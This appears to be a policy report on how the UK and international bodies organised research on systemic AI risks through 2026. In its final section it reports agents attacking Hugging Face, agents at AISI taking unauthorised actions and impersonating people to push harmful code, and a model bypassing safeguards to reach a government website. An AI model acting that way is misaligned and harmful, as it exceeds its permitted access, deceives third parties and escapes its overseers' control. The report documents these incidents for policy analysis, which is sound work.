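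| Who advises | AI Economics Institute and its advisory board | AISI, Home Office officials and child protection charities |
| Who can act | The Treasury and the departments for work, education and business | Police and prosecutors, Ofcom, the Home Office and AI developers |

The government has organised research on AI's effects on jobs better than it has organised its response to them. Suppose the AI Economics Institute finds that accountancy firms using AI hire a third fewer graduates. The education department could change training courses, the work department could help graduates find other jobs, and the Treasury could change the taxes that make employing people more expensive than buying software. Each department could reasonably wait for another to act first. The Minister for the Future of Work might coordinate them, but has no published duty to respond to the institute's findings.

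Making or possessing child abuse imagery is a crime in the UK even if AI generated it, so the bodies that deal with it can act without waiting for a debate about whether AI caused the harm. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity, finds the images online and gets them removed. Police can investigate the people who make them, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine online services that fail to deal with illegal material.

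Testing the models is harder, because a researcher who checks whether a model will produce such an image may commit a crime if it does. In November 2025 the government proposed changing the law so that authorised testers could make these checks. The policy work is also spread across more departments than before. AISI, which has studied the subject with the Home Office, now belongs to the Cabinet Office, while responsibility for online safety has moved to the culture department. If AISI found a weakness in a popular image model, it would need to tell the developer, the Home Office and Ofcom, but each would know what to do with the information.

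### Subjects with no clear owner

The most important gap is that no public body appears to have the task of finding out whether hospitals, banks and power companies all rely on the same model. AISI studies over-reliance in critical infrastructure, the AI Economics Institute plans to study the country's dependence on foreign suppliers, and financial regulators watch banks and insurers. Tracking dependence on one model across sectors was a natural use for the risk register.

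Regulators could collect much of this information from the firms they oversee. On 28 January 2026 DSIT wrote to 19 regulators, asking for plans by May on enabling safe innovation with AI and for annual reports on how their approach had helped innovation and growth, according to a minister's answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Bank of England and its supervisory arm, the Prudential Regulation Authority, replied to a related letter in April in *The Bank and the PRA's response to HMT, DSIT and DBT* (Breeden and Woods, 2026). If DSIT had also asked regulators to report each year which AI models their firms depend on most, the answers would have given the government an initial picture of that dependence.

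Responsibility for AI bias and discrimination has moved several times. AISI stopped focusing on bias in February 2025. A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* found it unclear whether the government still had a plan for dealing with it. DSIT's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit had worked on the responsible use of AI, but DSIT split up the unit's work in 2025 and gave the public sector part to the Government Digital Service, according to an answer on Parallel Parliament (2025). That service is now in the culture department, and the government's equality office has moved to the housing department. Both may do useful work, but a council that suspects its benefits software of discriminating would struggle to work out whom to ask.

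AISI studies emotional dependence on AI companions, but there is no obvious department to act on the results. The culture department is responsible for online safety and youth policy, while the health department would have to treat the people harmed. AISI has chosen not to cover AI's environmental effects, and the AI Economics Institute treats energy mainly as something the UK might run short of.

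### A central institute or many departments

A central institute has the advantage in technical expertise. AISI can recruit people who know how to test a frontier model, and 19 regulators could not each hire a team like that. Its large budget also helps. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts it at about eight times the $10 million a year its American counterpart receives. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced £10 million a year for research on how AI will change jobs and industry. That money is probably for the AI Economics Institute.

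Departments and regulators know more than experts on AI models about how AI is used and what happens when it fails. A health regulator, for example, can ask every hospital how long it can run on paper records, which an expert on language models may not know. For systemic risk, this knowledge is at least as scarce as knowledge of the models, because model tests are already well established and surveys of dependence on AI have barely begun.

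Bodies that already hold official data also have an advantage. HMRC has payroll records for nearly every employee in the country, but the law restricts who can see them. An institute inside the Treasury is still subject to those restrictions, although it can more easily get a minister to press for a data-sharing agreement. A university proposing the same study could wait much longer. The best arrangement may be for the institute to design the study and for HMRC or the Office for National Statistics to link the records and run the analysis, so that personal data never leave the organisation responsible for them.

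Neither structure guarantees independence from ministers. When the government founded AISI in 2023, it kept the people promoting new uses of AI in public services separate from the people testing models. Since July 2026 one minister has been responsible for both. This need not corrupt the research, but a minister who wants every hospital to adopt AI has a reason to postpone a report on hospitals' dependence on it. Spreading research across departments offers some protection because one minister can't delay all of it, but each department has its own programmes to defend.

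Rules on publication would probably do more for independence than moving an institute to another building. The Office for National Statistics is part of the state and still publishes figures that embarrass ministers, because it announces release dates in advance and ministers don't choose which figures come out. The AI Economics Institute could follow the same rules for its main indicators. Some other work may be worth keeping private, since officials might avoid modelling a collapse in graduate hiring if they expected the press to report on the draft. Companies may also insist on confidentiality before they share records.

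The best evidence for the central model concerns its chance of changing policy. Few regulators could get the response from a prime minister that AISI got. On 30 November 2026, Burnham told MPs that AISI believed, without being certain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. He asked AISI to publish its briefing letter to him and announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

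It is hard to know how much of this was due to AISI. A cyberattack using AI tools had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline the week before. Commentators quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* credit both the attack and the letter with changing his mind. The warning also concerned loss of control, a subject close to AISI's testing. AISI's work on emotional dependence has not led to a similar response, and a prime minister can give this much attention to only a few subjects at a time.

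A regulator reaches fewer people but may be able to act without anyone's permission. The Health and Safety Executive, for example, can change its own requirements for hazardous sites. Spreading the research therefore suits harms within one sector. Shared dependence and sudden job losses cross sectors, so they need someone at the centre with the authority to request data and assign each problem to a department. The new Cabinet committee could start by publishing the risk register with the responsible minister named beside each risk.

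## 2026: research priorities agreed across countries

No one can assign research to several countries the way a prime minister can assign a department to study hospitals' dependence on AI. Governments have instead asked scientists to summarise the evidence together and agree on what to study next. Four international groups published such work in 2026. None can spend a government's money or make a company hand over data, so their influence depends on who takes part and how convincing the results are.

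The countries that attended the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, asked for a regular scientific report on general-purpose AI. The UK government commissioned it, and AISI houses the secretariat, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report, and more than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the content.

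The experts discuss systemic risks to the labour market and human autonomy. They also consider societal resilience critical to managing harm from AI. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, this resilience means stronger critical infrastructure, tools to detect AI-generated content, and institutions that can respond to new kinds of threat.

AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks and possible remedies arrives slowly. The experts call this the "evidence dilemma", according to the law firm Wiggin. For example, a ministry may deprive pupils of useful help by restricting AI tutors now, but if it waits for five years of exam results, it may find that many pupils have learned less.

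The experts' role is to synthesise evidence for policymakers, not to recommend specific policies. This probably helps keep so many governments involved, because countries that disagree about regulation can still accept a common account of the facts. It also means a government can endorse the whole report without changing its policies.

### How Singapore drafted its list

Singapore organised a conference to turn this evidence into a research agenda. The first edition of the *Singapore Consensus* (2025) came out of an April 2025 meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries. A second meeting, on 18 and 19 May 2026, led to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published that July.

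The organisers started from the International AI Safety Report and other recent research agendas. They sent a draft to a 14-member steering committee and all the participants, then revised it over several rounds of written and spoken comments. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. Staff from the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes and the EU AI Office also took part, but nobody from US CAISI is on the list of contributors.

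All the contributors took part as individuals, so an OpenAI researcher who supports shared incident reporting has not committed OpenAI to reporting anything. The 2026 edition is explicitly "not a policy document", and it leaves out research on AI policy.

The 2025 edition had three pillars: assessing risks, developing safer systems, and controlling systems after release. Societal resilience got one paragraph at the end of the control pillar. In 2026 it became a fourth pillar because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. Downloadable models, whose safeguards users can remove, were also only an estimated 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models.

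This change was partly a reorganisation. The 2025 edition already covered tracing AI-generated content, verifying the identity of AI agents and logging what they do, but under the heading of control. The 2026 edition moves this work to the new resilience pillar and adds more on developers' own use of AI and on institutions for agents. Resilience therefore gained less new research than making it a pillar implies, though funders looking for the subject can now find it.

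### What the list asks researchers to do

The contributors consider the effects of AI on society "greatly under-emphasized in current research". They want field tests of its effects on work, inequality, education and mental health. Like drug trials, these could begin with small controlled groups and expand gradually. For harms that have not yet happened, they suggest the structured methods nuclear safety engineers use to work out how an accident could unfold.

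They also see a use for public data. Dai and colleagues found that talk of attachment and emotional dependence rose sharply in a ChatGPT forum on Reddit nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported the problem. AISI used the same kind of source to study outages. Such warnings are easier to find in hindsight, so a fairer test would be to publish predictions based on current posts and check them a year later.

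A second group of topics concerns monitoring AI across the economy. Researchers would study who uses large amounts of computing power, where downloaded models came from, and how people use AI services. They would also measure how far developers have automated their own research, for example by comparing the work that people and AI do and counting cases where an AI subverted its instructions. The contributors worry that developers who let AI check the safety of other AI may stop understanding their safeguards.

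On incident response, the 2026 edition recommends that governments and companies prepare for biological, chemical and cyber attacks and for deepfakes. It also covers AI tools for defenders, public education about scams, and institutions' ability to recover from disruption, for which it cites Gandhi and colleagues' framework.

Research on institutions for AI agents is the least mature. Suppose a hospital's agent orders medicines from a supplier. With an agreed identity system, the agent would present a credential naming its owner and stating what it may buy. The supplier could refuse an order outside those limits, and if the agent suddenly placed 10,000 orders, the supplier would know whom to call. Other suppliers could check the agent's record before dealing with it. The contributors also want research on contracts, mediation and market rules for agents, partly to prevent the gradual disempowerment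 of humans.

Identity systems work only if most agents use them. Some popular agents already ignore robots.txt, the file that specifies which pages of a website automated visitors may open.

The list largely omits shared dependence on the same AI models. The contributors want data on how AI spreads, which could reveal that many hospitals rely on one model, but the resilience pillar does not include research into such dependence.

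### Monitoring use without exposing users

The 2026 edition names privacy as one of the main obstacles to learning from AI companies' records of use. Two established techniques could help.

Differential privacy protects individuals by adding a small random error to each published figure. The size of the error depends on a number called epsilon. The method guarantees that including or removing any one person changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^epsilon. With an epsilon of 0.1, the probability changes by at most about 10%, so a published figure reveals very little about whether a particular person was in the data.

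For a count in which each person appears once, the usual method then adds an average error of 1/epsilon, or 10. That error is trivial if a company reports that about 50,000 people asked its chatbot for legal advice, but it makes the figure nearly useless if the company reports that 12 people became delusional after using the chatbot. The technique therefore suits research on widespread dependence better than research on rare harms. Each further statistic also reveals a little more about the people counted, so a company must limit how many it publishes or make the errors larger.

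Secure addition protects each company's data from the others. Suppose three companies want to know how many hospital contracts they have in total, but none will reveal its own number. Each splits its number into three random parts that add up to it, keeps one and gives one to each of the others. Each company then adds up the parts it holds and publishes only that sum.

| Company | Part held by A | Part held by B | Part held by C | True number |
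|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | −300 | −80 | 120 |
| B | −200 | 150 | 130 | 80 |
| C | 90 | 60 | −110 | 40 |
| Published sum | 390 | −90 | −60 | 240 |

The three published sums add up to the correct total of 240, though nobody has seen another company's number. With only three companies, any two could work out the third's number by pooling what they know, so the method is safer with more participants.

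The total is still a count of contracts. A hospital that buys from all three companies appears three times, and one that buys through a reseller may not appear at all. To find out how many hospitals depend on one model, the companies would also need to match encrypted customer lists, including their resellers' customers. This is technically possible, but someone would have to persuade the resellers to take part.

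### Reporting incidents in a common form

Incident reports are most useful when different organisations record the same kinds of facts. The World Internet Conference's November 2026 report, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, proposes common fields for what happened, which systems were involved, and the type and severity of the harm. It refers to the OECD's 2025 reporting framework, which countries can adapt to their own rules. Participants would also share near misses and agree on what stays confidential, whom to contact in each country, and how quickly to respond.

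Common fields in incident reports let researchers recognise when two reports describe the same event, which helps them estimate how many incidents nobody reported. Suppose companies record 60 serious incidents in a year and regulators record 40, with 12 on both lists. The companies recorded 12 of the regulators' 40, or 30%. If they also recorded 30% of all serious incidents, the total is about 200. The two lists together contain 88, so about 112 went unrecorded.

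This estimate assumes that an incident on one list is no more likely to appear on the other. Famous incidents will probably appear on both, which makes the estimate too low. Nobody could find the 12 matches unless the two lists used common fields.

The best-known count comes from the OECD, which automatically collects media reports of AI incidents and hazards. It recorded about 2,700 in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more in the first eight months of 2026 than in all of 2025. These figures partly measure journalists' interest, and the World Internet Conference report warns against treating their rise as growth in actual incidents.

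### What rivals can afford to share

Both editions of the Singapore Consensus argue that competitors can cooperate in "areas of mutual interest", meaning research and information that they can share with little harm to their competitive position. The idea draws on 2025 work by Bucknall and colleagues on where geopolitical rivals could cooperate on technical AI safety. Examples include risk thresholds, some evaluations, standards for agents, and hardware that can prove what a computer is running without revealing the program. The comparison is with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but collaborate on safety information.

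Incident data seem to fit this description well. If one company's agent deletes a customer's database, other companies can check whether their agents would do the same. A serious accident can also frighten customers away from the whole industry.

But a company can benefit from a reporting scheme without contributing to it. Suppose each of five developers can file a report that costs it £3 million in lawsuits and bad publicity but saves each of the other four £1 million. If every company files one report, each gains £4 million and loses £3 million, for a net gain of £1 million. A company that only reads the others' reports gains the full £4 million, so if every company reasons this way, none of them will file.

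The Consensus is therefore right that companies share an interest in having the scheme, but that doesn't mean each will contribute voluntarily. Confidential reporting would make contributing less risky for a company, and a legal duty would penalize withholding a report. Aviation relies on both, and countries investigate serious crashes whether or not the manufacturer wants to share its data. Near misses may be the easiest incidents to start with because they leave no victim who could sue.

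Cyber vulnerabilities are a harder case, because the information needed to fix one can also help an attacker. Rival countries often run the same software, so both benefit when its maintainers fix a flaw. But until the fix is ready, a country that knows about the flaw can use it to spy on the other. Telling a rival government about the flaw could also help that government attack a third country.

The answer therefore depends on when the information is shared and with whom. Someone who finds a flaw can tell the maintainer at once and everyone else after most users have installed the fix. Rivals can also share tools that write or test fixes with fairly little risk, although a tool that finds flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders. The 2026 edition prioritises faster repairs and tools that favour defenders.

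Fixing software vulnerabilities is becoming the bottleneck. According to the contributors, new AI models abruptly increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%. A maintainer who used to receive 10 reports a month would now receive more than 110, and would benefit more from help with writing and testing fixes than from a treaty on sharing more reports. Paying for such help is probably the better way for rivals to cooperate, since neither side has to reveal what it already knows.

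### The UN panel and the November report

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 with a "strictly scientific, non-political mandate", according to the UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. Its 40 members come from every region, and its co-chairs are Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. In the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), the Secretary-General described the panel's task as assessing the real effects of AI "across economies and societies", which makes systemic effects central to its work.

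The panel published a 59-page preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva for the first UN dialogue on AI governance. The panel warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, and it will publish its first comprehensive report in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). It also concluded that countries will not share AI's benefits fairly unless governments invest in infrastructure, skills, governance and cooperation (Media Rights Agenda, *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*). The panel has the broadest mandate of the four groups because the General Assembly represents every UN member, including countries with no AI safety institute.

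The World Internet Conference, the Beijing-based international organisation behind the November report, has no comparable mandate from governments. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the programme. A team of mostly Chinese researchers wrote the text. Companies such as Huawei and Alibaba contributed, as did bodies including the British Standards Institution and Smart Africa. The conclusions do not represent the position of any country.

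The report proposes cooperation in five areas: evaluating models, verifying companies' safety commitments, responding to incidents, governing agents and open models, and building countries' capacity. It also assesses 24 countries against 22 indicators, using public information up to August 2026. Most countries had done more to set up rules and institutions than to make them work. Only 6 of the 24 had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, and 7 had them for sharing risk information and holding exercises with other countries. The method probably favours countries that publish more, since a regulator that handles incidents quietly would leave little public evidence.

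The table compares the two agendas on six subjects.

| Subject | Singapore, July 2026 | World Internet Conference, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Shared reporting, as in aviation | Common fields, emergency contacts and joint exercises |
| AI agents | Identity, reputation and new market institutions | Limits on permissions, records, and ways to stop or reverse actions |
| Open models | Tests of deliberate retraining, and ways to trace a model's origin | Gradual release and records of redistribution |
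| Work and education | Field tests and forecasts | Long-term monitoring, with changes to training and teaching |
| Critical infrastructure | Faster repair of software flaws | Joint risk evaluations, including of infrastructure that countries share |
| Poorer countries | Safety tests in more languages | Low-cost tools, local-language materials and long-term support |

Both groups want comparable evaluations, shared incident reports and ways to trace what agents do. They differ mainly in emphasis, because Singapore's list is for researchers and the November report is also for governments. The report can therefore urge caution in developing AI far beyond human ability until its developers can show that it is controllable.

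The November report also comes closer to addressing shared dependence. It cites a 2025 finding by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, that a few suppliers of chips, cloud services and models dominate generative AI. One disruption could therefore affect many financial institutions at once. Joint evaluations of shared infrastructure could reveal the same dependence in energy or transport.

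Its evidence on slower harms includes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 high school students. Those who practised mathematics with an AI tutor that could give them answers did better in practice. After the researchers took the tutor away, these students scored about 17% lower in exams than students who had never used it. Singapore's contributors ask for studies like this one, which measure what people can still do without the AI.

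The agreement between these documents is weaker evidence than if four separate groups had reached the same list, because the same people helped to write several of them. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on Singapore's steering committee. Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University are also on that committee and contributed to the November report. The Singapore organisers used the International AI Safety Report as a source, and the November report cites both. The overlap does make the documents easier to combine.

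### Unranked priorities and government budgets

Singapore's contributors agreed on which priorities to list, but the 2026 edition acknowledges that they did not all agree on how to rank them. A funder can justify almost any AI safety project by pointing to some item on the list, so the list gives funders with fixed budgets little help in choosing between two good proposals.

A section for policymakers sorts the priorities into seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, child safety, mental health and consumer protection, AI agents, open models, and loss of control. A funder who budgeted by these areas would have no budget line for unemployment, education or hospitals' over-reliance on AI. The main text covers effects on work and education, but the policymaker section, which busy officials are most likely to read, largely omits them.

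The World Internet Conference report offers a rough way to rank risks by urgency and potential consequences. Urgent but localised harms, such as voice scams, need a rapid response. Widespread harms that build up slowly, such as job losses, need long-term monitoring. Urgent harms that could be widespread and hard to reverse need safeguards before release. The rest need routine management.

These categories help to choose a type of response, but they have no thresholds. An outage that stopped AI software in every hospital for a day would be urgent and widespread, but mostly reversible except for any deaths it caused. Two officials could reasonably put it in different categories and fund different research.

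No government has to pay for anything on these lists, and none appears to have said publicly that a list changed its research budget. The closest case is the Network's research agenda on synthetic content, which had its own funding. But the members announced the agenda and the money together, so the agenda may have described spending they had already planned.

The UK's new funding for research on jobs and industry came eight months after the International AI Safety Report discussed risks to the labour market. The report may have influenced the funding, but British politics is probably enough to explain it, because the Treasury already had an institute for the subject.

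Funding decisions also influence which priorities get listed. The organisers of the 2025 Consensus drew on the research agendas of AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so large funders had already chosen some of the agreed priorities. Smaller funders may benefit more from the list. A ministry with no AI experts could base its first call for proposals on Singapore's list, and would probably write a better call than if it started from nothing.

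Funders could make any effect of the priorities visible by labelling each new grant with the priority it serves. Singapore could then publish the total funding for each priority before the next edition. Even if contributors can't agree on a ranking, they might agree that the next grant should go to a priority that has received no funding.

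## July to December 2026: agent incidents, access to models and new money

In July 2026, the month Singapore published its research priorities, AI agents attacked real organisations during two tests. A third case, involving an Australian government website, became public in September. The incidents tested how well governments share information. That autumn, the UK put new money into AI security.

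### Who found out, and when

From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents in a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, an American research organisation, investigated independently and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

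The second incident happened at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had run a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in ten of those runs took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and posed as several people to win approval for it. The project's maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

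AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July, and AISI stopped the runs within an hour. It briefed the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency, the same day, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. It told GitHub, which hosted the project, before disclosing the incident publicly. Cyber Daily dates the disclosure to 4 August. AISI also contacted other affected parties and planned an independent review with METR.

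In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained access to files on a government website, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The site held health statistics, and the model had bypassed its safeguards during training. Neal Swaelens, who runs Manifold Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that the breach took months to detect and disclose. Neither article gives the date OpenAI told the Australian government.

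| Incident | When the agents acted | Who noticed | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face by 16 July, OpenAI on 20 July | 16 July |
| AISI's hacking exercise | 25–28 July | AISI on 28 July | 4 August |
| Australian government website | Months before disclosure, according to Swaelens | Unclear | September |

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions at AISI, in nine of its 43 runs. That is about a fifth, but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had created. Hammond and colleagues had warned that tests of single agents miss such behaviour, and researchers now have two real cases to study.

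AISI advises caution in interpreting its case. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It can't be certain whether the agents understood that their targets were real. Some runs had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible to complete by legitimate means, but in some other runs an agent broke the limits even though it had what it needed.

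### The American request to withhold models

In late September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior official said that the US wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

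AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in September that Anthropic had not given AISI access to Claude Mythos 5.1, which only American organisations could use. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic had declined twice within a month to submit a model.

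Reports differ on how strict the measure was. Mint describes a request to two companies, while Infosecurity Magazine describes a block on all testing bodies outside the US. British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the US had lifted the restriction, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes the change to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. On 12 October, Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list them all, so it is unclear whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

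Narayan was confident that access would continue but said a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

AISI's agreements with developers are voluntary, and having several protects its access to models less than it seems to. Suppose it has agreements with five companies, each with a 10% chance of withdrawing in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance of losing all five that year is 1 in 100,000. If one government can make all five withdraw and has a 10% chance of doing so, the chance is at least 1 in 10. The ten firms that buy one model under ten brand names make the same mistake of treating shared risks as independent.

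The effect on research depends on the subject. Testing a model before release requires the developer's permission, and the developer may now want the US government's permission too. Researchers can use released models or public data for persuasion trials, surveys of chatbot users and counts of agent tools. Research on how businesses use AI falls in between, because the four AI companies that promised to share insights with the AI Economics Institute are all American. There is no sign that the White House has objected to that work, but if it does, the companies' promises are too vague to offer much protection.

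Downloadable models can partly substitute for closed ones. In one comparison, AISI found that two recent downloadable models had about the same hacking ability as closed models released four to seven months earlier. That delay is serious in cybersecurity, because attackers may get the newest models before defenders have prepared. It matters much less for a study of whether hospital staff are losing their skills, since hospitals rarely install a model in the month it is released.

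The EU's legal powers would not fully solve the problem either. The Commission can demand access to models covered by the AI Act, but a company that supplies a model only to American organisations could argue that it has not put the model on the EU market.

The UK can offer testing work in return for access. In July, AISI and CAISI, the American institute, jointly tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, an open model. An agreement that guarantees AISI access in exchange for such work would be more reliable than another minister's lobbying. AISI would also have to show that it can test models safely, and in October it published an update on the security changes it had made since its own incident.

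### What the UK announced and what it paid for

MPs had asked about preparedness before the summer. On 18 March, one asked how AISI would systematically receive information about incidents in critical national infrastructure, according to Parallel Parliament. On 12 October, eleven weeks after AISI discovered its own incident, Narayan announced measures that included plans for reporting. The budget package followed later that month. The table shows where the main promises stood in early December.

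| Measure | Position |
|---|---|
| Frontier AI to find flaws in government systems | Two pilots complete, with an extension promised |
| Extra money for AISI | £120 million pledged in the October budget package |
| National AI Biosecurity Lab, to detect and track biological threats | £100 million pledged |
| AI tools to find flaws across critical infrastructure | Included in the budget package, amount unclear |
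| Methods for containing incidents involving AI agents | Assigned to AISI, the NCSC and the culture department |
| Reporting and review of serious incidents | Planned as amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill |
| National Cyber Action Plan | Promised "soon" |

The work on government systems had the clearest results. The two pilots helped find and fix more than a thousand potential weaknesses, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026). Narayan said a central monitoring service had also helped cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight.

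The reporting plan was much less certain. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the bill would be amended, but according to WAM's report of the announcement, the government was only "examining" stronger legal protections. No such amendment appears to have become law by early December.

Narayan wanted the changes to cover near misses as well as serious incidents, and to reduce AI-driven risk across essential services. Swaelens pointed out that the result would depend on which organisations had to report, what counted as frontier AI and how the law defined an incident. A duty limited to British operators of essential services would have covered none of the three incidents above. To cover similar incidents, the law would have to apply to developers and testers, including AISI, and somehow reach companies abroad.

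The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gives the budget figures, which the government published on 24 October, four days before the budget. AISI's annual budget is roughly £60 million, going by the Associated Press's comparison with the American institute, so an extra £120 million would double it if spent over two years, or raise it by half if spent over four.

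On 30 November the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed that AI developers should have to report incidents and accept independent assessment, that people should stay in control of AI and that the public should benefit from it. He wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. AISI was due to propose international technical standards before a G20 meeting in Florida in December.

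AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), supplied much of the scientific case in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. They told Burnham there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

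AISI also shared its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra with Burnham before publishing them on 1 December. The model solved AISI's most advanced hacking test in just over five hours, for about £38, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. AISI had expected the test to stay useful for months. AISI had worked with a pre-release version, so access to at least one new American model had continued after October.

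On 4 December, King Charles launched ten voluntary principles for AI with executives from the main developers. One principle is that AI's benefits and burdens "should be shared fairly" (LBC, *King warns ‘little time to lose’ to protect humanity from AI threats*). The principles are not meant to shape regulation (The National, *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology*, 2026), and they include no funding for research.

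### The Turing Institute's programme

The Alan Turing Institute published its own list of priorities in September, in *Frontier AI Risks: A Practical Way Forward*. Qazinform's *Turing Institute urges action on frontier AI risks* lists the report's five main threats as cyberattacks, democratic instability, AI that does not behave as intended, loss of meaningful human control, and chemical and biological misuse. Democratic instability and, in part, loss of control concern society as a whole. The list does not include jobs, emotional dependence or many organisations relying on the same model.

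The researchers do recommend verifying whole systems, including the people, organisations and processes around a model, which could bring some of those subjects back. For example, a hospital's AI could pass every test and still be dangerous if nobody on the night shift has the authority to turn it off.

They also see the AI "kill switch" as a metaphor, because engineers have not shown they can safely shut down systems already in use. A few weeks later, an executive at the security company Okta asked the government to consider kill switches for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In the Turing Institute's view, someone should first find out what would stop working when the switch is used, which is a question about dependence on AI.

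The Institute plans a major research programme on the security risks of transformative AI. It also wants binding rules and international testing. Without a budget or a list of projects, it is hard to know how much of the programme will concern society.

### The White House accord and the US-China dialogue

The US took two steps in September that could give researchers more information. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Auditors might see incidents that never become public. But the accord is voluntary, and researchers can't use an auditor's report to a company's board unless the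 company shares it.

Four days earlier, the US had announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a wider dialogue on advanced AI (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The channel could stop either country from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack. But it is not a research programme, and neither government has to tell other countries what it learns. Shared incident reporting, which the Singapore Consensus recommends, would require both governments to use common definitions and release at least some of the data.

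US public funding for such work remains small. The American institute has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to the Associated Press, but its budget is still a fraction of AISI's. Trump has dismissed international guardrails, so the UK may find it easier to agree on testing methods with American scientists than to agree on rules with him.

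### Was coordination the weak point?

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI companies and governments concentrate on preventing failures and neglect joint planning for when prevention fails. Companies state in their safety policies when they will withhold a model, but other organisations can't tell from these policies how a company would act in a crisis. Companies neglect joint planning partly because each must pay alone for standby staff or a delayed release, a form of underinvestment that Nagaraj and Lee also describe.

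Uncertainty makes cooperation harder. Mengesha cites climate experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg in which players had to contribute enough money to avoid a shared disaster. When they didn't know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even though it would have left them all better off. Companies and governments likewise have less reason to prepare if they don't know what the others will do.

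He proposes a "scenario response registry". A public authority would publish scenarios chosen by an independent panel, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. Good plans could help a company win government contracts, and a company that broke its promises might lose a bond.

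Suppose an agent gets into a government website. The developer plans to tell the website's owner as soon as it notices. The owner plans to shut the site down once the developer calls, and the cybersecurity agency plans to act when the owner asks for help. Each plan looks sensible, but if the developer doesn't notice the intrusion, nobody acts. Reading the three plans together makes it possible to find this gap before an incident happens.

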